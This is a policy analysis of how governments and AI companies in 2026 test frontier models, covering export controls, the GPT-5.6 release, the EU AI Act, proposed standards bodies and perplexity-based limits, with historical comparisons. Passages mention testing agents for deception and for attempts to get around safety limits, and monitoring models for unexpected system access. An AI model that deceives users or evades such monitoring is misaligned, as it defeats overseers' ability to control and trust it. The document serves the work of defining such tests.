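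The government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export them, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. This commitment covers the company's conduct and doesn't set a performance standard for other developers' safeguards.

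Anthropic also publicly committed to giving government testers early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It promised to provide staff and computing power for the tests.

The dispute led to work on a shared measure of how serious a jailbreak is, which Anthropic says the industry lacks. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Under its proposal, a jailbreak scores higher if it:

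- gives the user abilities well beyond those of existing tools;
- works for many different kinds of attack;
- takes little effort to turn into an attack;
- is easy for others to find.

Security teams already use a common scale of this kind for software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. As Anthropic describes it, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same work. Anthropic published this proposal on the day the government lifted the controls on its models, so other companies and governments have reason to check whether the criteria are too lenient. Even a rough common scale would have given Anthropic and the Commerce Department a way to state what they disagreed about.

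### The delay of GPT-5.6

The government next turned to OpenAI. On 24 June, before the company launched its next model, GPT-5.6, Lutnick discussed it with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. The source said the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and it wanted to be sure companies with such models had adequate safeguards.

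TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) relays a report that the request for a staggered release followed concerns from the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices. The administration reportedly believed this would let intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals and hostile governments had the model.

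OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers on 26 June. Accounts differ on how much the government controlled who was in the group. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *Fortune* that the government had to clear customers before they got access. TechSpot also reports that the administration approved customers case by case, and adds that the eligibility criteria were unclear. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government about the partners' participation.

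OpenAI did publish results from its own tests. The most capable version, Sol, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but didn't produce a complete working attack on its own under the conditions tested. OpenAI therefore placed it below "Critical", a threshold for hacking ability in its safety framework. But the company acknowledged that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people may use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave this as one reason for a phased release.

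The company had also used over 700,000 graphics-processor hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. Its announcement doesn't include results from the government's tests, so readers can see how GPT-5.6 compared with OpenAI's threshold but not with the government's.

OpenAI wrote that this kind of access process shouldn't become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users and from people who defend computer networks. It accepted the limits as the strongest path to a broad release within weeks, while working with the administration on a repeatable process. In Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company attributes the episode to a period when the government had announced a plan to evaluate new models but hadn't yet explained how it would work.

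A source told Axios that the administration approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 on 7 July (*Scoop*, 2026). The same article describes the government and companies as negotiating access case by case. OpenAI released the model to the public two days later (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

### What the critics object to

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Neither summer case quite fits the claim about preventing releases, because the government restricted Fable 5 after its release and only delayed the broad launch of GPT-5.6 by about two weeks.

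The complaint about criteria has more support. The closest thing to a public criterion is the unnamed source's remark that the government wants to check the safeguards of any model as capable as Mythos. This gives developers some idea of which models the government may want to check, but not of what those models must do to get approval.

The Center for American Progress argues that the government's actions amount to a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. Two weeks after that, OpenAI agreed to limit its own launch. The think tank infers that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. This is plausible, although OpenAI said it agreed to the limits in order to reach a broad release quickly.

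The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It worries mainly that officials who don't have to publish their reasons could use the same power to punish a critic or help a favoured company. It notes that the administration had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over the company's dealings with the Defense Department.

Anthropic, ARI and the Center for American Progress all accept that the government should be able to block or restrict a dangerous model, as long as the law sets out how. Under ARI's proposal, an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Such a process would still need a technical standard. A judge asked to review the Fable 5 order would have had to decide whether the Amazon report showed a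 serious weakness without an agreed measure of seriousness.

### The White House Accord

In the autumn the administration turned to the companies' internal controls. On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce a process for internal controls that monitor its models' alignment in critical areas, so that they don't access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. The companies committed to having minimum internal standards for these controls by 31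 January 2027, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

These commitments set deadlines for the companies but leave most of the content to them. Each company can choose its auditor and, as far as the published terms show, decide what the auditor may see. It can also decide what counts as unexpected access. One company might count any connection outside a test environment, while another might count only connections that cause damage. Both could report by the end of January that they had met their minimum standards.

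The accord is a process standard, but it could still be useful if the auditors published what they checked. Outsiders could then compare the six sets of standards and ask the companies with weaker ones to explain why. The terms reported after the December meeting don't include publication.

ARI counts three states that have enacted laws requiring developers to publish frontier safety frameworks. It objects that these laws don't guarantee that the frameworks are adequate.

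### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act legally requires evaluation of the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as having systemic risk. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the European Commission can designate other models. Coverage therefore depends mainly on the amount of computing used in training, whereas the US order uses measured hacking ability. The amount of computing is easier to establish before anyone has tested the model, but it is a rougher guide to what the model can do.

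Article 55 of the Act requires developers to evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to document adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The duties have applied since August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Standardised protocols are still not available for most dangerous capabilities, though the drafters assumed they would be.

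Until European standards exist, developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter requires signatories to assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, so the list is open, unlike the closed lists that Ziosi and colleagues criticised in company frameworks. Evaluators must put enough effort into eliciting a model's capabilities to match what a realistic misuser could achieve.

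The developer sends its safety framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. For each new model, it also submits a report with the evaluation results and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Independent external evaluators must normally test the model too. A developer can skip external testing if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if the developer searched for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. Few specialised evaluators exist, so the second exception could matter a good deal.

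Signatories define their own criteria for acceptable risk and must justify them to the AI Office. This requirement goes beyond what Ziosi and colleagues found in most company frameworks. But the AI Office could accept different thresholds from two developers for the same hacking test.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

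A recall would affect a model in Europe much as the US export controls affected Fable 5. Unlike with the export controls, a published law sets out the grounds and procedure, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the fines. Developers in Europe and the US still can't look up the score at which the Commission would consider a recall.

### Britain and China

UK AISI, like CAISI, tests models before release by agreement with developers. Its access can be close, as with Fable 5, whose safeguards its testers helped to attack before launch. The US government restricted the model anyway, which shows how little formal weight UK AISI's findings carry abroad.

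In 2024 the institute also released Inspect, free software that other testers can use to build and run evaluations. If two laboratories use it for the same test, they can share the code that presents the tasks, supplies the tools and scores the answers. They still have to agree on the tasks and on how much effort to put into elicitation.

China has gone furthest in setting numerical pass marks. In 2024 its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, the basis for a national standard that took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document covers services for the public in China and lists 31 risks, including content that undermines state power, discrimination, infringement of business secrets and inaccurate answers.

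The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions to cover these risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Testers also draw at least 300 questions from a separate set that the service should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. They draw at least 300 from another set that it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. AILuminate has no such check on excessive refusals.

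Providers whose services could influence public opinion submit a safety assessment when they register with the authorities before launch. The marks therefore have legal consequences, unlike AILuminate grades. But each provider assembles its own questions within the required categories, so a 92% from one company may reflect easier questions than a 90% from another. Many of the categories reflect the Chinese government's political controls on speech. The tests cover a chatbot's answers, not its hacking ability, so a chatbot that meets all three marks could still be able to break into a company's network.

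### International declarations

Governments have also begun to make joint commitments on AI safety. 21 countries and the EU issued a joint statement on 22 September 2026. In November, a smaller group of governments and ten AI companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit lists the signatory countries as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere.

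The companies agreed to permit some independent testing of their models, to give early warnings, and to shut systems down when failures threaten to spread. They also agreed to disclose the capabilities and risks of frontier models, and to develop and follow common technical standards. BetaKit says it isn't clear how anyone will enforce these commitments. "Some" independent testing could mean giving an outside laboratory full access for a month or letting it use the public version for an afternoon.

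The United States, China, Google and Meta haven't signed the Paris call, though they still can. The two governments' absence matters most, because nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese. Without Google, only two of the three companies behind the planned joint standards body have promised under the call to follow common technical standards.

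## What common process has been proposed, and how would it work?

In June or July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, each published a plan for someone other than the developer to examine frontier models. They disagree about who may stop a model's release. Hassabis describes the testing in the most detail, and the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning grew out of his proposal.

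### The Hassabis plan

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that the United States set up a standards body for frontier AI. It could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation, which an industry runs or funds to write and enforce rules for its members. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokers under a federal agency's supervision.

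AI companies would provide most of the money. Hassabis expects the body to need substantial funding, because it would require a great deal of computing power and world-class technical staff. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he said independent members should form the majority.

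The body would decide which models count as frontier models and write the tests for them. It would also encourage their developers to publish technical details, protect their computer systems, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research.

### One model's path through the process

For example, a developer might finish a model in February 2027 and want to release it on 1 April. The dates and scores here are invented, but the steps come from Hassabis's plan.

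The developer first has to find out whether the plan covers its model. A model is "Frontier-class" if it reaches thresholds on benchmarks that the body chooses. Suppose one threshold is 60%, and the model scores 55% with one attempt at each task and 68% with ten. Hassabis doesn't say who runs these qualifying tests or how many attempts they allow, so the developer could honestly report that its model is above or below the threshold. He expects developers to want the frontier label for its prestige, but they may want it less once a frontier model can fail a test and lose its place on the market.

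The body would update the benchmarks and thresholds as AI improves. If it raises the thresholds to keep up with the best models, a model that needed testing in 2027 could be exempt in 2028, even though it is just as good at hacking. If it doesn't raise them, the process will eventually cover ordinary products, including those of the start-ups that Hassabis wants to exempt. Thresholds for dangerous abilities could stay at the level where the danger begins, but Hassabis doesn't say whether the qualifying benchmarks would measure dangerous abilities or general ones.

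If the model qualifies, the developer would voluntarily share it up to 30 days before release, so from 2 March at the earliest. Hassabis gives no minimum, so a developer that shared its model on 29 March would also have taken part. He doesn't specify whether testers would get a low-refusal version or only the public one. He also doesn't define release, so if the developer gives the model to selected customers in March, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 in June, the 30 days might count back from that date or from the public launch. Any earlier use by the developer's own staff falls outside the process.

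The body would write the test protocols and work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on national security. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other serious dangers. For agents, testers would look for deception and attempts to get around safety limits. They would also check, for example, whether the model marks its images as AI-generated and reasons in text people can read.

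These checks could easily give a mixed result. The imagined model might be of no use for making biological weapons, but deceive its user in three of 1,000 agent tasks and produce images without a watermark. Hassabis doesn't give a pass mark for any of these tests or a rule for combining their results into one verdict.

The body would at first consult the frontier developers when developing tests for their models. Hassabis wants it to eventually build held-out tests, whose questions developers don't see. This is meant to prevent overfitting, in which a model does well on familiar test questions but worse on new, similar tasks.

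Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every quarter at first and replacing those that have become too easy. If a new set came into use on 1 April, the imagined model would have taken the old tests, and a rival submitted a week later would take the new ones. The body could still compare the two models by keeping some tasks the same in both sets. Hassabis doesn't discuss this, and he doesn't say whether a released model must take the new tests or whether an update to it needs a new review.

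Suppose that on 20 March the testers find a simple way to make the model write working attack code. As long as the process is voluntary, the developer can still release the model on 1 April. The plan doesn't require the developer to fix the problem first or the body to publish the finding, although developers would work with the body on critical weaknesses found after release.

Hassabis writes that once the protocol has proved "effective and robust", frontier models could soon have to pass it before deployment in the US market. He does not say who would judge the protocol or what evidence would be enough. Congress or a regulator would have to make the test compulsory, and someone would have to hear appeals from developers whose models failed.

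Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers if the situation became serious enough. This is a much larger power than testing one model, and he doesn't say what would trigger it or who would decide.

### Anthropic would let the government block a model

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares the proposal of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation. The government could stop a dangerous model from being deployed, much as the agency can ground an unsafe aircraft.

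Under the proposal summarised in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, developers would do much of the testing. They would test their models for four catastrophic risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. They would publish a summary of the results, and at least one qualified independent evaluator would publish a review of their tests and risk reports. The government could block or deter the deployment of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

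According to Axios, Amodei wants the government to have the power to block a release from the first day. Anthropic's summary is more flexible, allowing policymakers to start with a lighter approach and adapt it as models become more capable and independent evaluators more established. Anthropic also calls for concrete safeguards against misuse of the power to block. It published the proposal on 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models.

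The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the threshold at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. They would cover only developers that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A company can check these numbers before testing anything, so the dispute over 55% and 68% wouldn't arise. But a start-up with no revenue yet that spent $300 million on a very capable model would be exempt, even if the model was dangerous.

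### OpenAI would require a test but allow release

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposes compulsory testing by CAISI for the most capable models, once the agency has enough staff and expertise. CAISI would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. It could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

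CAISI would work to a deadline set by law. If it missed the deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026), in a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology that borrows the blueprint's title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that this would make the requirement weakest when CAISI was busiest. She suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. That seems a better rule, since an untested model could do irreversible harm, while waiting a few more weeks would cost the developer some sales.

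OpenAI gives no reason in the blueprint for denying CAISI a veto. Khan thinks the lack of a veto reduces safety, but she accepts that it is legitimate to want to prevent a single government censor from blocking a company's release. A published warning would have some force, because customers would see it and a court might later ask why the company ignored it. But neither publicity nor liability would reverse a catastrophe, the kind of harm the blueprint mainly addresses.

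The blueprint fills two gaps in Hassabis's plan. It calls for clear rules on when a new version of a model needs another test, and for regular assessments by outside organisations certified by CAISI. These assessments would also cover powerful models that companies use only internally. Khan doubts that the country needs a new industry of certified assessors for about five frontier developers, when government testers could do the work.

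OpenAI and Anthropic also differ on existing state laws. OpenAI wants the federal framework to replace those that cover the same risks. Anthropic would let federal law override them only if the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. Khan warns that Congress could abolish working state rules years before CAISI has the tests to replace them.

| | Hassabis | Anthropic | OpenAI |
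|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the tests | The standards body, at first in consultation with developers | Developers; governments and industry set standards for evaluators | CAISI, with input from developers and others |
| Who runs them | The body, with federal agencies, National Laboratories and possibly outside auditors | Developers; an independent evaluator publishes a review | CAISI before release; certified assessors at intervals |
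| What a failure triggers | No stated consequence at first; later, no release in the US | The government may block or deter release | Recommended changes and publication; the developer decides |
| Who is covered | Models above benchmark thresholds, from any country, open or closed | Models above 10^25 operations from companies above a revenue or spending limit | "The most capable" models, with no figure given |

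The attack code that testers found on 20 March would therefore lead to a different outcome under each plan. Hassabis's voluntary phase would let the developer release the model without telling anyone. OpenAI's plan would let the developer release it with a public warning from CAISI. Under Anthropic's plan, the government could stop the release if it judged the risk of catastrophe significant.

### The body the companies are planning

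Hassabis briefed the Trump administration, rival developers and European officials before he published his plan. He told Axios in July that he wanted the body running before the end of the year. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

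Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The companies had first wanted federal oversight, and accounts differ on why they didn't get it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the same report, blames public opposition from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang. Both may be true, since opposition from two prominent critics could have reduced officials' support for the order. According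 to 李, the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

SAFA would support third-party testing before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also certify auditors and spell out what developers must do to keep their existing voluntary promises. This could help the companies that signed the White House Accord, each of which otherwise writes its own minimum standards.

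The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should test models itself. 李 reports that some members doubt CAISI has the resources for increasingly complex tests and want to add more tests to those it already runs. The group also hadn't settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work, or whether they would duplicate it.

If SAFA only wrote test methods, CAISI could use them and add classified tests, and a developer would submit each model once. If both organisations tested models, they could reach different conclusions about the same model. The Commerce Department could still restrict a model that SAFA had approved, as it restricted Fable 5 after UK AISI and others had tested its safeguards. A SAFA test would protect a developer from sudden intervention only if the government agreed to rely on it.

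SAFA's powers are equally unclear, and Stan notes that nobody has set out how it would enforce its standards. Without a law behind it, SAFA could perhaps expel a member that broke the rules, but it couldn't stop that member from releasing its model. The current plan therefore leaves out the last stage of Hassabis's proposal, in which a model must pass testing before it can be released in the United States.

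The three companies had already founded the Frontier Model Forum with Microsoft. According to 李, they intend SAFA to have more power than the Forum to enforce standards, and to take part directly in testing. A sceptical person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding another organisation.

SAFA's launch was still unconfirmed on 4 December 2026. Any claim that it has begun work needs confirmation from one of the three companies or a major news organisation.

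### Pachocki's limit on development

A test before release comes too late if the danger arises while a company is still building a model or using it privately. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, which they could measure earlier. He also wants them to use it when they set shared safety standards.

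Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Models predict one token at a time, and a token is a word or part of a word. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that a model gave to the *i*-th token before seeing it, the average loss over *N* tokens is

L = −(1/N) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N)

and the perplexity is *e*^L. Suppose a model gave the correct token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another. Its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen each time among four equally likely tokens. Better predictions mean lower perplexity.

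The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports the post's values of L, or log-perplexity. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI saw new abilities in hacking and mathematics below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. The company expects further large changes between about 0.70 and 0.68. If the logarithms are natural, a drop in L from 0.99 to 0.76 means that perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

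Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until people are better able to understand and monitor AI. One possible condition for crossing it is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* reports that he considers this urgent because AI could help make fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and monitoring might not keep up.

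Perplexity has a practical advantage over the hacking test because developers can measure it during training, without tools or clever prompts, so they could stop before they reached the limit. It is also more informative than the amount of computing used, because developers keep learning to get better models from the same computing power. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made this point in a personal capacity in replies that thezvi collected in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The same argument counts against the threshold of 10^25 operations in Anthropic's plan.

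However, developers can't yet compare their scores. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. One splits the passage into 250 tokens and scores 0.8, while the other splits it into 200 tokens and scores 1.0. A limit of 0.9 would stop the first developer and allow the second to continue. Measuring loss per character would solve this, but developers would still need to test on the same text, which none of their models had seen. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, which its rivals don't have and presumably wouldn't accept as a neutral test. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also objected that laboratories' scores aren't directly comparable.

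The more serious weakness is that a model can become much more capable while its perplexity hardly changes. Perplexity reflects the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train it further, for instance to reason at length before answering. thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that time. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning adds ability without lowering perplexity, which is a good reason for his "other measurements". Those would probably have to include tests of dangerous capabilities, whose results depend on tools and effort.

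Pachocki hasn't proposed a first limit or a date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that the plan doesn't specify what progress in monitoring would lift the limit, or who would verify it. Outsiders would need access to unreleased models to check the scores. Evaluators working inside the laboratories might have that access. OpenAI has at least published its own measurements, which helps competitors and gives other developers something specific to respond to.

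### Who objects, and why

ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta's Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should make sure its own products are safe. Huang similarly sees safety as an engineering problem for companies to solve and thinks regulation could slow innovation.

There is a good argument for several approaches, because if every developer relies on the same test, they will all miss any danger it misses. OpenAI's blueprint likewise says that evaluation needs more than one source of expertise. But a common test can be a minimum, with developers free to add others. Hassabis replies that companies are in an intense race and aren't giving themselves enough time to understand what they build. Meta's approach doesn't change that, because a company that tests carefully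 still risks falling behind one that doesn't.

Other critics accept the need for standards but don't trust the companies writing them. The Straits Times reports that Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused the leading US laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He says the dispute is over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. Cohere later signed the Paris call, promising to follow common technical standards, so it would be unfair to call him an opponent of standards in general.

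Gomez's concern applies particularly to developers of open models, who could be shut out while their competitors write the tests and then have to pass them later. 李 reports that SAFA's first round of evaluations isn't expected to include Meta or many open-model developers, but that its standards could apply to them once their models reach the threshold. Axios notes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups would find it much harder.

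Hassabis offers open-source developers places on the board and exempts all models below the frontier. Anthropic's revenue and spending limits would also exempt small companies. A small developer would lose these exemptions once its models reached the frontier or it outgrew the limits. Khan compares the tests in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier group, and says the effect depends on where the threshold is and who pays. A standards body could reduce the burden by charging large members more and testing small developers' models for free.

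Places on the board wouldn't settle the technical question of what an open model should have to pass. The developer of a closed model can pass by adding filters, and can strengthen them after release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the filters, and the developer can't take it back. Testers would reasonably judge the open model by what it can do without safeguards. Two equally capable models could then get different results, and the open model's developer would be right that it faced a harder test. The body could defend the difference if it showed that the open release added to the danger, for example by comparing the model with those people can already download.

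Antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors that reduce competition, could also limit what the companies agree on. Rivals often write technical standards together, and an agreement on how to run a hacking test should be fairly easy to defend. An agreement not to develop models beyond a certain point is riskier, because competitors would be promising each other to hold back their products. Both Pachocki's limits and the slowdown Hassabis mentions could raise this problem.

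In its June blueprint, OpenAI asks policymakers for "legal certainty" so that frontier developers can work together on safety. The request doesn't mention antitrust, but fear of an antitrust case is a likely reason for it. OpenAI's examples are sharing threat intelligence, evaluation methods, lessons from incidents and best practices. They don't include joint limits on development, so Pachocki's proposal may need broader legal protection than OpenAI requested. One solution would be for a public authority to set the limits, so that companies were obeying a rule and not making a private deal. SAFA would have no such authority behind it if it started without government oversight.

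The last objection is that no US body has much power over Chinese developers. Hassabis would apply his tests to frontier models from any country. Once the tests were compulsory, the government could keep a Chinese company that refused them out of the US market. It couldn't make the company submit a model for testing if the model was released only in other countries, or recall an open model that people had already downloaded. This gap already matters because Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report.

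Hassabis hopes a US framework will be the starting point for international standards. Altman has suggested something closer to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Axios describes his proposal as a US-led forum that would certify countries and companies, and use access to frontier models and markets as an incentive to comply. Access is a weaker incentive for China, which has capable models and a large market of its own.

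The more a common process would slow US developers down, the stronger this objection is. A review of up to 30 days would shorten whatever lead they have only slightly, and it could reveal dangers in American models whether or not Chinese companies took part. A limit on development, however, could last until researchers invented a better way to monitor AI. US companies that kept to it could lose their lead while Chinese developers continued, so they have much more reason to insist that China join a development limit than a testing scheme.

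## How did other industries agree on a safety test?

The three companies planning SAFA are rivals that would have to agree on tests for their own products. Boiler makers, carmakers and chemical companies have faced the same problem. Most accepted a common test only after a government or an insurer gained some power over their sales. Engineers could usually check these tests against real accidents.

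### Steam boilers

A steam boiler bursts when the pressure inside is more than its metal can withstand, and the escaping steam can destroy a building. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) reports that thousands of boilers exploded in the United States and Europe in the nineteenth century. Most explosions got little attention outside the town where they happened. No US state had a legal code for boilers, according to ASME's *Engineering History*.

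In March 1905 a boiler explosion at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, injured 117 and levelled the building. Another industrial boiler exploded in the state the next year. A five-person Board of Boiler Rules then drafted a short document, which the Massachusetts legislature endorsed. The document limited cast-iron systems to 25 pounds per square inch and included guidelines for plugs and rivets, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*.

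State rules protected the public, but if every state wrote its own, a boiler that was legal in one might be illegal in the next. Ohio introduced boiler rules in 1911, and ASME began planning a common code the same year. ASME had discussed uniform methods of testing boilers as early as 1885, but earlier attempts at standardisation had been less successful. By 1911 manufacturers had a commercial reason to accept a common code, because states were starting to regulate them anyway and a single code would let them sell the same boiler everywhere. Some manufacturers and railway managers still opposed regulation. The volunteers who wrote the code for ASME included both makers and users of boilers, so the companies that would have to follow it had a say in its contents.

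The first edition set the pass mark by calculation. For the cylindrical shell of a boiler, the highest permitted pressure was

P = (TS × t × E) / (R × FS)

where TS is the tensile strength of the steel, t the thickness of the plate, E the strength of the riveted seam as a share of the strength of solid plate, R the inside radius and FS a factor of safety. The code set this factor at 5 for new boilers. Suppose the steel has a strength of 55,000 pounds per square inch, the plate is half an inch thick, the seam is 80% as strong as the plate and the radius is 30 inches. The shell should burst at about 733 pounds per square inch, so the permitted pressure is a fifth of that, about 147. An inspector could check the arithmetic, then have the finished boiler filled with water and pressurised to one and a half times the permitted limit, here 220.

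Engineers chose the factor of 5 by judgement. They knew that steel could have hidden flaws and that rivets corroded, so they set a margin wide enough to cover what they couldn't measure. This worked because they could calculate the bursting pressure.

ASME published the 1914 edition of its boiler code in 1915, ten years after the Brockton explosion. ASME could not enforce the code, but states could adopt it into law, and 49 of the 50 states and every Canadian province have now adopted parts of it. Insurers also had leverage. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company had been inspecting the boilers it insured since the 1860s. The code grew from 114 small pages in the first edition to more than 16,000 pages in the 2001 edition, and over 800 volunteers work on it at any one time.

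### The lawsuit over crash-test dummies

Carmakers first fought over the dummies used to measure crash forces. A 1966 law required the US government to set practicable and objective safety standards for cars. In 1970 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered carmakers to protect people in a crash without relying on them to fasten a seat belt, which in practice meant airbags. A car would pass if the forces on the dummies inside it stayed below set limits in crashes at up to 30 miles per hour.

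Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and an association of importers challenged the rule in court. Judge John Peck wrote for the majority in *Chrysler Corporation, Petitioner, v. Department of Transportation et al., Respondents* (1972) that the government could make carmakers develop safety devices that didn't yet exist, but couldn't make them develop the instrument for measuring those devices at the same time. Engineers had written the official description of the dummy for use in research. It allowed the neck to be anywhere from very stiff to very flexible, which significantly changed the forces on the head. Two dummies that fit the description could also give quite different chest readings.

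NHTSA had offered to disregard a failure in its own tests if the carmaker's properly conducted tests showed a pass and the dummies explained the difference. Peck called this assurance illusory, because officials would still have to judge whether the dummies had caused the difference. He wrote that an objective test gives identical results under identical conditions, and that its outcome is based on instrument readings rather than people's opinions. The court told NHTSA to specify a dummy that would give comparable results in different laboratories, and to delay the airbag requirement until carmakers had been given reasonable time to work with the dummy.

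Judge William Miller dissented in part. He thought the ruling would indefinitely postpone a device that could save many lives, and that the government could require carmakers to help develop the test. NHTSA issued detailed specifications for a new dummy, the Hybrid II, in 1973. But the government didn't issue a new airbag rule until 1977, so the dummy was only one cause of the delay.

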